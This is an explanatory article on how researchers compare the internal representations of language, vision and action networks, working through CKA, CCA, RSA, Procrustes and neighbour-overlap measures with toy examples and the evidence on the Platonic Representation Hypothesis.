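# Do language, vision and action representations in neural networks converge? The evidence and the similarity measures behind it

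## What does it mean for two networks to represent things alike?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers from the previous layer's list. The lists between input and output are the network's internal representations. Training determines how they are computed, and no engineer decides what the numbers should stand for. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) uses "representational alignment" to mean the extent to which the internal representations of two systems agree. The term does not refer to aligning AI with human values.

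*Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations* (Milano and Nolfi, 2026) argues against an older expectation that networks that learn from text, networks that learn from images and networks that learn to act would have little in common. The reasoning behind that expectation is that data and objectives shape a network's internal structure, so different ones should produce specialised structures that do not carry over. A language model's structure would reflect the statistics of words, an agent's would reflect the demands of movement, and the two would be incompatible. At the other extreme, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed in 2024, holds that such networks converge to a shared statistical model of reality. Deciding between these views requires a way to compare the internal structures of networks that have no parts in common.

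### One row per input, one column per neuron

Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, define a representation as the table of activations $R \in \mathbb{R}^{N \times D}$ that a layer of $D$ neurons produces for $N$ inputs, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. Each row is the vector that represents one input at that layer, which many papers call an embedding. A network with forty layers therefore has forty representations of the same picture, so any claim that two networks "represent pictures alike" depends on which layers are compared. For text, a language model usually produces a vector for each token (a word or a piece of one), so a researcher who wants one vector per sentence must also choose how to combine them. Milano and Nolfi average the token vectors at a late layer.

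The obvious way to compare two such tables is column by column, neuron 17 against neuron 17. This fails at once if one layer has 768 neurons and the other 4,096. It fails for equal widths too, because the numbering of neurons is arbitrary, and because what a layer encodes need not sit in single neurons at all. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, give the algebra. Let $X$ be the activations of a layer and $W$ the weights through which they feed the next one. Multiply $X$ by any invertible matrix $A$, and $W$ by its inverse:

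$$(XA)(A^{-1}W) = XW.$$

Every column of the table may have changed, but the next layer receives exactly the same input as before, so the axes a network ends up with are a matter of chance in training.

Researchers disagree about how much of this freedom a comparison should ignore. Reordering, rotating or reflecting the axes preserves all distances and angles between the rows, but stretching some directions more than others does not. Kornblith and colleagues want a measure that ignores rotations and overall scale but is sensitive to uneven stretching. One reason is that, in practice, networks that start from different random weights end up with similar dominant directions, so the relative sizes of the directions carry information. The other reason is a theorem. If a measure ignores every invertible map, and the layers have at least as many neurons as there are inputs, then all full-rank representations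 get the same score, whatever the networks have learned.

### Comparing relations instead of neurons

The way round the problem is to leave the neurons alone and ask how each network relates the inputs to one another. Take an invented case with three inputs, a network A with two neurons and a network B with three:

| Input | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (3, 0) | (1, 2, 2) |
| dog | (3, 3) | (3, 3, 0) |
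| truck | (−3, 3) | (1, −1, −4) |

In both networks, cat and dog are 3 apart, dog and truck are 6 apart, and cat and truck are about 6.7 apart. The three points therefore form the same triangle in B as in A, although B's triangle is tilted into a space with one more dimension and no column of B matches a column of A.

The table of similarities between every pair of inputs is the similarity matrix, which Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, call the kernel of a representation $f$:

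$$K(x_i, x_j) = \langle f(x_i), f(x_j) \rangle.$$

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. With inner products, the whole table is the Gram matrix $XX^{\top}$. A rotation $Q$ doesn't change this matrix, since $(XQ)(XQ)^{\top} = XQQ^{\top}X^{\top} = XX^{\top}$. The matrix is $N \times N$ regardless of the layer's width, so two networks' matrices can be compared cell by cell. Alignment is then the similarity between two tables of similarities. Researchers measure it in several ways, and the best known is centered kernel alignment (CKA).

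The idea is much older than the networks people now apply it to. In 1970 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman argued that the mind's representation of a square need not be square. It only has to be closer to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a flash of green light. They called this a second-order isomorphism, meaning that the relations among the representations match the relations among the objects, however different the representations are from the objects themselves.

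Philosophers reached the same point while arguing about meaning. Paul Churchland proposed that the content of a concept lies in its position in a network's activation space. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore replied that positions are comparable only within the same space, and that two spaces are the same only if their axes mean the same, which presupposes the sameness of meaning that needed explaining. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, answered that we can compare two networks without identifying their axes, by giving both the same inputs, listing the distances between all pairs of the resulting points in each network, and correlating the two lists.

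They tried this on small networks that learned to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each sample was a set of light readings, which the experimenters coded in four ways, as if for four species with different eyes. They trained five networks on each code. Networks with the same code but different random starting weights correlated above 0.87 at their hidden layer. For three of the codes, correlations between networks trained on different codes were still above 0.8. Some of that agreement existed before any learning, because two of the three codes correlated almost perfectly as raw inputs. The third had a correlation of only about 0.6 with either of them, so its rise to above 0.8 is more telling. All the networks also learned the same five labels, which in itself makes their hidden layers more alike. A text model and an image model don't share a set of labels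 like this, so agreement between them is less expected and more interesting.

Neuroscientists needed the method because two brains have different numbers of neurons, so their neurons can't all be matched one to one. Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues (2008), in *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey*, showed the same 92 pictures of objects to two monkeys and four people and recorded from a region that serves object recognition. The monkey data came from electrode recordings of 674 single cells, and the human data came from brain scans that pool a great many cells into each cube about two millimetres wide. For each species, they calculated how different the responses to each pair of pictures were. The resulting two 92-by-92 tables matched closely. In both species, responses to animate and inanimate things formed separate groups, responses to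 faces were very similar to each other, and the finer similarities within a category also agreed. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), published a month earlier, named the procedure, usually shortened to RSA, and proposed it for comparing brains with computational models as well. Kornblith and colleagues drew on this work when they brought CKA to modern networks.

### Pairing a picture with a sentence

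All of this assumes that both systems receive the same inputs. A monkey and a person can look at the same photograph, but a text model cannot take in a photograph and an image model cannot read. Researchers get over this with paired data. Huh and colleagues took images $x_i$ from Wikipedia together with their captions $y_i$, and computed one matrix from each side:

$$K_{\text{img}}(i,j) = \langle f_{\text{img}}(x_i), f_{\text{img}}(x_j) \rangle, \qquad K_{\text{text}}(i,j) = \langle f_{\text{text}}(y_i), f_{\text{text}}(y_j) \rangle.$$

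Cell $(i,j)$ of the first matrix holds the similarity of pictures $i$ and $j$, and the same cell of the second holds the similarity of their captions. Only the pairing of pictures with captions connects the two models, and that pairing is rough because a caption leaves out most of what a picture shows.

For action, the pair is an instruction and the behaviour that fulfils it. Milano and Nolfi used BabyAI, a simulated grid of rooms with coloured balls, boxes and keys, where a demonstrator program carries out requests such as "go to the red ball". Their agent learned to copy the demonstrator's moves, a method known as behavioural cloning. They then compared the agent's vectors for the instructions with those of other models. The behaviour shapes the agent's vectors during training, but in the comparison every model receives the same sentences. An "action representation" in this sense is a sentence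 representation shaped by learning to act, which is narrower than a representation of a movement.

The models in these experiments fall into a few kinds:

- Text-only language models learn by predicting words. LLaMA, from Meta, predicts the next token from those before it; the older BERT fills in words that the training procedure has hidden.
- Image-only encoders turn a picture into a vector. DINOv2, also from Meta, learned from images without captions.
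- Joint image-text models learn from both at once. OpenAI's CLIP trained on about 400 million images with their captions, under an objective that rewards similar vectors for an image and its own caption and dissimilar vectors for mismatched ones.
- Agents map what they observe, and often an instruction, to actions.

CLIP needs separate treatment in arguments about convergence because it is trained to match images with captions. When a language model aligns well with CLIP's image vectors, the captions account for part of that alignment. Huh and colleagues found higher alignment with language models for CLIP than for vision models trained without language supervision. A cleaner test compares a model trained only on text with one trained only on images.

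### Three claims that run together

The claim that representations converge can mean that their alignment exceeds chance, that it grows as models become more capable, or that all models are approaching a single common representation. Each claim needs different evidence, but people often treat evidence for the first, which is the weakest, as evidence for the last, which is the strongest.

Unrelated networks can score above zero on a similarity measure, so researchers have to estimate the score expected by chance before they can show that alignment exceeds it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) estimates it by reassigning one model's vectors to the wrong inputs, recomputing the score, and repeating this many times. The true pairing has to score higher than nearly all of the shuffled ones. One common measure is the fraction of an input's $k$ nearest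 neighbours that two networks share. For unrelated networks, its expected value is $k/(n-1)$ with $n$ inputs, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among a thousand inputs. For measures built on inner products, the chance level depends on the width of the layers and can be far higher. A score above chance is enough to reject the strict form of the older expectation, that the structures are simply incompatible. But two networks could score above chance just because both separate animals from vehicles, without agreeing on any finer distinctions.

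Showing that alignment grows with capability requires models of varying capability, a measure of capability that does not depend on alignment, and an alignment score that rises with that measure. Huh and colleagues ranked language models by how well they predict text and found that the better ones align better with vision models. But better models also tend to be bigger. Gröger and colleagues show that wider layers raise the chance level of many similarity measures, and that deeper networks offer more pairs of layers to search when a study reports only the best-matching pair. Either effect can make scores rise with model size even when the networks are unrelated, so the correction for chance has to repeat the whole search on shuffled data. Even a rise that remains after this correction has more than one possible cause, since more capable models may also share more of their training data.

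The claim that networks are heading toward a common endpoint goes further, and Huh and colleagues openly present it as a hypothesis. In what they call the Anna Karenina scenario, after Tolstoy's line about happy families, all strong networks represent the world in the same way. The Platonic hypothesis adds that this shared representation reflects a statistical model of the reality behind the data. Rising alignment scores establish neither, because they can level off far below full agreement. Evidence for a common endpoint would be networks with data and training as different as possible aligning almost as closely as two good models of the same modality do. The highest alignment in Huh and colleagues' vision-language comparison was 0.16 on a scale that runs to 1, and they leave open whether the rest is noise or real difference. They also concede that researchers who all try to imitate human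 abilities could steer their systems to a common endpoint for reasons that have little to do with reality.

It also matters what is supposed to match when networks converge. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) calls the notion of convergence "underspecified" because two networks can give an input the same neighbours but place them at different distances. Whether the neighbours match also depends on how many candidates there are. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) includes cases where, in a larger pool, an image model and a language model each find a better match for an item than before, but no longer the same one. No amount of training could remove some differences. Huh and colleagues give the example of "I believe in the freedom of speech", which no picture conveys. They suggest that when two kinds of input carry different information,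 alignment can rise only as far as the shared information allows. They made no claim of convergence for action in 2024, writing that robotics did not yet have a standard way of representing the state of the world.

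## How does CKA compare two sets of activations?

Centered kernel alignment takes two tables of activations for the same $N$ inputs, $X$ from one layer and $Y$ from another, and gives a number between 0 and 1. Four inputs are enough to do the whole calculation by hand. Here are two invented networks with two neurons each:

| Input | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| cat | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
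| car | (−3, 1) | (−3, −1) |
| truck | (−3, −1) | (−3, 1) |

In both networks, the first neuron separates animals from vehicles. The second neuron varies much less, and it groups the inputs differently in each network. A's second neuron groups dog with car and cat with truck, while B's groups dog with truck and cat with car. Only B's second neuron could represent size. Across the four inputs, the correlation between the two second neurons is exactly zero.

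### From activations to a score

The first step is to center the activations by subtracting from each column its mean over all the inputs. In matrix form, this is multiplication by $H = I - \frac{1}{N}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The columns in the example already sum to zero, so centering doesn't change them. In general, centering shifts the points so that their mean lies at the origin. *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (Alvarez, 2026) proves that this preserves every distance between inputs.

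Centering matters because inner products, unlike distances, depend on where the origin is. If we replace the first neuron of both A and B with one that outputs 10 for every input, the two networks no longer have anything in common, because the new neuron carries no information about the inputs and the remaining neurons are uncorrelated. Without centering, their score would be 160,000/160,016, or more than 0.999, but with centering it is 0.

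Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment*, introduced the centered version to choose a similarity function for a learning algorithm. They compared the function's similarity matrix with one built from the correct labels. In a toy problem with two perfectly separable classes of equal size, the older uncentered score was 0.71, while the centered score was 1. They also measured how well each score correlated with the accuracy of various similarity functions on five real datasets. On four datasets, the two correlations differed by at most 0.1. On the fifth, the correlation was 0.95 for the centered score and −0.45 for the uncentered one.

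The second step is to form the two Gram matrices, $K = XX^{\top}$ and $L = YY^{\top}$. With rows and columns in the order dog, cat, car, truck, they are

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 8 & -8 & -10 \\ 8 & 10 & -10 & -8 \\ -8 & -10 & 10 & 8 \\ -10 & -8 & 8 & 10 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad L = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 8 & -10 & -8 \\ 8 & 10 & -8 & -10 \\ -10 & -8 & 10 & 8 \\ -8 & -10 & 8 & 10 \end{pmatrix}.$$

They differ only in the cells that relate an animal to a vehicle, where −8 and −10 have changed places.

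The third step treats each matrix as one long list of numbers and takes the inner product of the two lists. Each row contributes $100 + 64 + 80 + 80 = 324$, so the total is 1,296. Up to a constant, this is the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), a statistic that was designed for testing whether two sets of variables are independent:

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(K, L) = \frac{1}{(N-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH).$$

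The trace, tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries, and the two $H$s center the matrices if they aren't already centered. When the matrices contain plain inner products, an HSIC of zero means only that no neuron in one layer is linearly correlated with any neuron in the other. With some other similarity functions, zero implies that the two layers' activations are fully independent.

HSIC cannot serve as a similarity score on its own because it grows with the size of the activations. Doubling every activation in A would quadruple it, although the inputs would still relate to one another exactly as before. The last step therefore divides by the HSIC of each matrix with itself:

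$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K, L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K, K)}\,\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(L, L)}}.$$

The constants cancel. In the example, $K$ and $L$ each have an inner product of 1,312 with themselves, so CKA is $1296/1312$, or about 0.99. Geometrically, CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two centered matrices, treated as vectors with $N^2$ entries (*SOTAlign*, 2026).

A cosine can be negative, but CKA can't, and the reason is an identity that also gives a second way to compute it. For centered $X$ and $Y$,

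$$\langle XX^{\top}, YY^{\top} \rangle = \|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. A sum of squares is never below zero. Substituting the identity into the definition gives the formula for linear CKA, the version that uses plain inner products:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}.$$

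The left side of the identity compares how the two networks relate inputs, while the right side compares their neurons. $Y^{\top}X$ has a cell for every pair of neurons, one from each network, and each cell is their covariance times $N-1$. In the example, the only non-zero cell is the 36 for the first neuron of each network, so the sum of squares is $36^2 = 1296$. Although CKA never matches neurons one to one, it amounts to adding up the squared covariances of all these pairs. The neuron side also takes less memory and computation when there are many inputs. For 50,000 images, each Gram matrix has 2.5 billion cells, while two layers of 768 neurons need only tables of 768 by 768.

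Kornblith and colleagues applied CKA to neural networks in 2019, but the measure already existed. They point out that linear CKA is the same quantity as the RV coefficient, which statisticians have used since 1976, and Tucker's congruence coefficient, which dates from 1951.

### Why two networks that disagree score 0.99

The example has an uncomfortable result. The networks disagree completely about their second feature, and the score is almost perfect. To see where the disagreement went, break each table of activations into its principal directions. Each direction has a pattern, a vector of length 1 that records where the inputs lie along it, and an eigenvalue, which is proportional to the variance of the activations along it. Write $\mathbf{v}_i$ and $\alpha_i$ for the patterns and eigenvalues of $X$, and $\mathbf{w}_j$ and $\beta_j$ for those of $Y$. In these terms, linear CKA is

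$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \alpha_i \beta_j\,(\mathbf{v}_i \cdot \mathbf{w}_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \alpha_i^2 \, \sum_j \beta_j^2}}.$$

The squared inner product of two patterns is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they are unrelated. CKA weights each squared inner product by the variance of the first pattern in its network multiplied by the variance of the second pattern in the other network.

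In both example networks, the eigenvalues are 36 and 4. The animal–vehicle patterns coincide and contribute $36 \times 36 = 1296$. The second patterns are unrelated and contribute nothing, but if they had coincided, they would have added only $4 \times 4 = 16$. The second feature accounts for a tenth of each network's variance but can change the score by only 1.2%, and a feature with a hundredth of the variance would hardly affect it.

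This also matters outside small examples, because real networks often have a few directions with far more variance than the rest. Kornblith and colleagues compared two networks trained from different random starting weights to sort the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes. The two networks' similarity matrices had similar effects on the directions with the largest eigenvalues, but there were far fewer of these directions than dimensions in the layer. In the last layer before the output, the shared part had about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes. A high CKA between two such networks is therefore good evidence that they make the same main distinctions, but weak evidence about anything finer.

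### What CKA ignores, and the case for ignoring no more

Rotating or reflecting a layer's activations, or reordering its neurons, doesn't change the Gram matrix, so it doesn't change CKA either. Multiplying all the activations by the same factor also has no effect, because the normalisation cancels it.

Uneven stretching does change the score. If both networks tripled the output of their second neuron, all the eigenvalues would be 36, and CKA would fall from 0.99 to $1296/2592 = 0.5$. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) makes the general point that copying a neuron has the same effect as stretching it. Nine copies of the second neuron in each network would also lower the score to 0.5, although the copies add no information.

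CKA's sensitivity to invertible linear maps looks like a flaw, because the next layer of a network can undo any such map. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older method that researchers were using to compare layers before 2019, is unaffected by these maps. It finds the weighted combinations of neurons in each layer that correlate best with each other, and it gives no extra credit for variance. In the example, one pair of combinations has a correlation of 1 and the other a correlation of 0, so the average is 0.5 with or without the stretching.

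Kornblith and colleagues have a practical objection to this and a deeper one. The practical objection is the theorem that such a measure becomes useless once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs. The proof takes a few lines. Let $X$ and $Y$ be any two tables with $N$ rows and $p \geq N$ columns, both of rank $N$, meaning that no row is a combination of the others. Add $p - N$ further rows to each, chosen so that the enlarged square tables $X'$ and $Y'$ are invertible. Now define $A = X'^{-1}Y'$. Then $X'A = Y'$, and the first $N$ rows of this equation are

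$$XA = Y.$$

So an invertible map $A$ turns $X$ into $Y$, whatever the two tables contain. A measure $s$ that ignores such maps must satisfy $s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z)$ for every third representation $Z$. For example, a linear map can move a thousand points in general position in a space of 4,096 dimensions to any other thousand positions, so their arrangement can't affect the score. The condition is easy to meet in practice. Some convolutional networks, the standard design for images at the time, have layers with more neurons than the whole training set has images.

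The deeper objection is that linear maps of the input can affect gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights. In the simplest case, a linear model, gradient descent learns first along the directions in which the input varies most, and if training stops early, the solution depends on the input's scale. Rotating the input makes no difference to training. On this view, variance is part of what a layer has learned, and a measure that discards it cannot distinguish two networks that agree only on their highest-variance directions from two that agree only on their lowest-variance directions.

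A similarity measure that ignores both rotations and the rescaling of single neurons must also ignore every other invertible linear map, because any such map is a rotation, then a stretch along the axes, then another rotation.

Some later evidence favours keeping the variance. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) tested how well measures separate families of models, by comparing scores within a family with scores across families. Measures that preserve either the geometry of the representation or the responses of single units did best. Two variants of CCA had separations of 1.0 and 1.6 on a standard index, against 3.0 for a measure that allows only rotations. However, separating families is only one possible use of a similarity measure. The argument from training makes it plausible that high-variance directions matter more,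 but it does not establish that their importance grows with the *product* of their variances, which is how CKA weights them. Kornblith and colleagues leave open whether another weighting would be better.

### Other kernels, and other versions of CKA

The "kernel" in the name is the function that fills the similarity matrix. The inner product is the simplest choice. The main alternative is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, also known as the Gaussian kernel, which turns distance into similarity:

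$$k(\mathbf{x}_i, \mathbf{x}_j) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|\mathbf{x}_i - \mathbf{x}_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Two inputs with identical activations have a similarity of 1, and the similarity falls toward 0 as their activations move apart. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how fast it falls. Kornblith and colleagues set $\sigma$ to a fraction of the median distance between activations, so that scaling all the activations by the same factor also scales $\sigma$ and leaves the score unchanged.

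In network A, the median distance is 6. With a bandwidth of 0.8 times the median, the similarity is 0.92 between dog and cat, which are 2 apart, and 0.46 between dog and car, which are 6 apart. With a bandwidth of 0.2 times the median, these similarities drop to 0.25 and less than 0.00001, so a narrow bandwidth limits the comparison to close neighbours. CKA still stays high in this example because the networks disagree only about distant pairs. It is again about 0.99 with the wider bandwidth and rounds to 1.00 with the narrower one.

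At the other extreme, when $\sigma$ is large, RBF CKA approaches linear CKA. The exponential is then close to $1 - \|\mathbf{x}_i - \mathbf{x}_j\|^2 / 2\sigma^2$, and centering removes the constant. Alvarez shows that centering the matrix of squared distances and multiplying it by −½ gives the centered Gram matrix. The difference between RBF and linear CKA shrinks in proportion to $(\rho/\sigma)^2$, where $\sigma$ is in units of the median distance and $\rho$ is the largest distance divided by the median. A dataset with a few very distant points therefore needs a larger $\sigma$ before the two versions agree. Kornblith and colleagues found that the two gave similar results in most of their experiments, and they used linear CKA by default.

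In *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024) examined the code that accompanied five papers and needed 12 names to cover everything called CKA. The versions differed in the kernel, the formula for estimating HSIC from a finite sample, and whether the final number was the cosine or the angle. They gave widely different scores on the same pair of datasets, and no simple conversion turns one version's scores into another's. A published CKA of 0.6 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version produced it.

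Estimating CKA from a finite sample biases the score, and better HSIC formulas reduce this bias. However, *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) proves that no estimator of CKA can be unbiased. The paper also studies a related distance without the normalisation, $\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K) + \mathrm{HSIC}(L,L) - 2\,\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)$, which does have an unbiased estimator.

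### The test that made CKA popular

CKA became popular largely because of one experiment. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten convolutional networks with the same ten-layer design on CIFAR-10, each from different random starting weights. For every layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another. They reasoned that a good similarity measure should match each layer to the same layer in the other network, such as the fourth to the fourth. They left out the output layer, so a random guess among the remaining nine would be right about 11% of the time.

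| Measure | Correct layer found |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.8 × median distance | 99.3% |
| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.2 × median distance | 80.6% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear HSIC (CKA without the normalisation) | 22.2% |
| SVCCA (CCA after dropping low-variance directions), better of two versions | 15.1% |
| CCA, better of two versions | 10.6% |

CKA did far better than the CCA family, which earlier studies had relied on and which did little better than guessing. The HSIC row shows how much the normalisation matters. Without it, a layer can score higher than the correct match just because its activations are large.

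Earlier work had suggested that networks with different starting weights have little in common in their middle layers. The CKA result gave reason to think that this conclusion was due to the similarity measures used. Kornblith and colleagues also used CKA as a diagnostic tool on a network they had made eight times deeper by repeating layers. They found that more than half of the layers were nearly the same as the last one. A simple classifier trained on each layer confirmed that accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

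The advantage did not carry over to Transformers, the design behind today's language models. The same paper repeats the test on ten Transformer encoders trained to translate English into German, each with 12 sublayers of equal width. Every measure did far better than chance, apart from one or two weak results for linear regression. Linear CKA was right 74% to 96% of the time and the better version of CCA 88% to 95%, depending on where in the sublayer the researchers read out the activations. These results are in an appendix, but for comparisons that involve language models they are arguably more relevant than the rest of the paper, and they give no strong reason to prefer linear CKA to CCA.

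The test also assumes that the experimenters have correctly decided in advance which representations should be similar. *ReSi*, a benchmark for similarity measures (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), classes this approach as "grounding by design". The assumption is reasonable for networks that differ only in their starting weights, but nobody knows which layers of a vision model and a language model should correspond, or whether any should. The test also requires only that the right layer score higher than the wrong ones. A measure could pass with scores of 0.95 against 0.94, or 0.3 against 0.2, so passing does not establish what any particular value of CKA means.

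A similarity measure can pass this test and still miss large changes in a representation. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, confirmed that CKA copes well with random starting weights. It rates layer 7 of one BERT model as closer to layer 7 of another than to layers 4 or 10 of its own network. They then deleted the principal directions of BERT's last layer one by one, starting with the smallest. They counted the damage as detectable once the altered layer was further from the original than the same layer of a separately trained BERT was. With CKA, they had to delete 97% of the directions to reach that point. By then, the accuracy of a simple classifier that used the layer to judge whether a sentence was positive or negative had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. The eigenvalue formula predicts this insensitivity,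 and the experiment shows that the directions CKA barely registers can carry information that matters for a task.

CKA can also err in the other direction, falling when a change makes no difference to what the network does. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) cut a trained image network in two and rejoined the halves with a linear layer that at first passed the activations on unchanged. They then trained only this layer, to lower the CKA between the activations before and after it without harming the network's accuracy. CKA fell below 0.7, while accuracy stayed essentially the same. For comparison, pairs of separately trained networks of this type averaged a CKA of 0.92 once the researchers had fitted a linear layer to connect them.

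In the ReSi benchmark, Klabunde and colleagues put 24 similarity measures through six tests, such as whether a measure can distinguish models that learned from correct labels from models that learned from random ones. CKA came first for language models, eighth for vision models and eleventh for networks that process graphs. Even in language, its results were uneven. For BERT models trained to judge film reviews, CKA tracked differences in the models' individual predictions fairly well, with a correlation of 0.48, but it did not track differences in their overall accuracy at all. All six tests compare models that take the same kind of data, so the rankings don't show how well CKA compares a language model with a vision model.

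## What do the other similarity measures detect that CKA does not?

Cloos and colleagues have collected about 100 similarity measures from 14 software packages. Studies that compare vision models with language models use only a few of these, but even those few can produce very different scores on four inputs. In the dog, cat, car and truck example, each network's first neuron has high variance and separates animals from vehicles, and the two networks' second neurons are uncorrelated. The CKA score for this pair is 0.99, while scores from other measures range from 0.38 to 1.

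### Matching directions: CCA and SVCCA

Canonical correlation analysis finds the best-correlated pair of weighted sums of neurons, one from $X$ and one from $Y$, and then further pairs, each uncorrelated with the ones it has already found. The $i$-th canonical correlation is

$$\rho_i = \max_{\mathbf{a}_i,\,\mathbf{b}_i}\ \mathrm{corr}(X\mathbf{a}_i,\, Y\mathbf{b}_i).$$

There are as many of these correlations as there are neurons in the narrower layer, a number called $p$ here. Researchers report either their mean or the mean of their squares. In terms of the principal patterns $\mathbf{v}_i$ and $\mathbf{w}_j$ of the two layers, the mean square is

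$$\frac{1}{p}\sum_i \rho_i^2 = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i,j} (\mathbf{v}_i \cdot \mathbf{w}_j)^2.$$

Kornblith and colleagues point out that CCA is CKA without the variance weights. In the example, the canonical correlations are 1 and 0, so CCA gives 0.5 by either average.

Because CCA ignores variance, a direction that contains almost nothing but noise counts as much as the main one. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) therefore first keeps only the largest principal directions needed to explain a fixed share of the variance, often 99%, and then averages the canonical correlations of what remains. The threshold can change the result. For the example networks, SVCCA gives 0.5 at 99%, where it keeps both directions, and 1 at 90%, where it keeps only the animal–vehicle direction.

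CCA is also a poor guide to which inputs a network treats as similar. Suppose we multiply the output of network A's second neuron by four. CCA between the old and new versions of A is 1, the maximum, because an invertible linear map connects them. But the dog's nearest neighbour changes from the cat to the car, because the cat's distance grows from 2 to 8 while the car's stays at 6. The other three inputs change their nearest neighbours too.

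### Comparing distances: RSA and Procrustes

Representational similarity analysis starts from the distances between all pairs of inputs. In the example there are six:

| Pair | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| dog–cat | 2 | 2 |
| car–truck | 2 | 2 |
| dog–car | 6 | 6.3 |
| cat–truck | 6 | 6.3 |
| dog–truck | 6.3 | 6 |
| cat–car | 6.3 | 6 |

In the version that Gröger and colleagues use, RSA replaces each distance by its rank in the list and correlates the two lists of ranks:

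$$\mathrm{RSA} = \mathrm{corr}\big(\mathrm{rank}(\mathbf{d}_X),\ \mathrm{rank}(\mathbf{d}_Y)\big),$$

where $\mathbf{d}_X$ and $\mathbf{d}_Y$ are the lists of $n(n-1)/2$ distances among $n$ inputs. For A and B, this gives 0.5. With ordinary correlation instead of rank correlation, the same six distances give 0.99. Ranking treats the step from 6 to 6.3 as being as large as the step from 2 to 6, so it magnifies exactly the disagreement that CKA barely registers. A paper that reports "RSA" without naming the type of correlation leaves this open. The choice of distance matters as well, since some studies use one minus the correlation between two activation vectors instead of the straight-line distance.

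Procrustes distance works on the points themselves. It rotates or reflects one centered set of points to fit the other as closely as possible, and measures the mismatch that is left:

$$d(X, Y) = \min_{Q}\ \|X - YQ\|_F, \qquad Q^{\top}Q = I.$$

This assumes layers of equal width, but one can always pad the narrower layer with columns of zeros. Expanding the square gives

$$d^2 = \|X\|_F^2 + \|Y\|_F^2 - 2\,\|X^{\top}Y\|_*,$$

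where $\|\cdot\|_*$, the nuclear norm, is the sum of a matrix's singular values. A natural similarity score that ignores overall scale is therefore $\|X^{\top}Y\|_* / (\|X\|_F\|Y\|_F)$. In the example, $X^{\top}Y$ has the singular values 36 and 0, and both squared norms are 40, so the score is $36/40 = 0.9$.

Procrustes similarity weights features by their share of the variance. CKA adds up the *squares* of the same singular values, which gives the largest features much more than their share. If the second features of A and B had matched, they would have contributed 10% of the Procrustes score (4 of the 40 units) but only 1.2% of the CKA score.

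Here too, the score depends on how the distance is normalised. Gröger and colleagues turn the distance into a score with $1 - d/\|Y\|_F$. For A and B, the distance is $\sqrt{8}$, so this formula gives 0.55, while the other gives 0.9.

### Comparing neighbours

The measures so far all take account of inputs that are far apart. Mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap, which some papers call precision-at-k, considers only close ones. For each input $i$, it finds the $k$ closest other inputs in each network and counts how many of them, $s_i$, the two sets have in common. The score is the average share:

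$$\text{overlap} = \frac{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_n}{nk}.$$

Neighbour overlap depends only on which inputs are in each neighbour set, not on their distances, their order or anything about the inputs outside the set. Its name is easily confused with "mutual nearest neighbours", which *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines as two points from different sets that are each among the other's nearest neighbours. Unlike neighbour overlap, that definition needs distances between the two sets, so both must already lie in a common space.

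In both example networks, the dog's nearest neighbour is the cat and the car's is the truck, so the overlap at $k=1$ is 1, compared with a chance level, $k/(n-1)$, of one third. The dog's second neighbour is the car in A and the truck in B, and the other inputs differ in the same way, so the overlap at $k=2$ is 0.5. That is below the chance level of two thirds and is the lowest possible score for two neighbours, since any two pairs chosen from three inputs share at least one input. At $k=3$ the overlap is trivially 1, because every other input is a neighbour.

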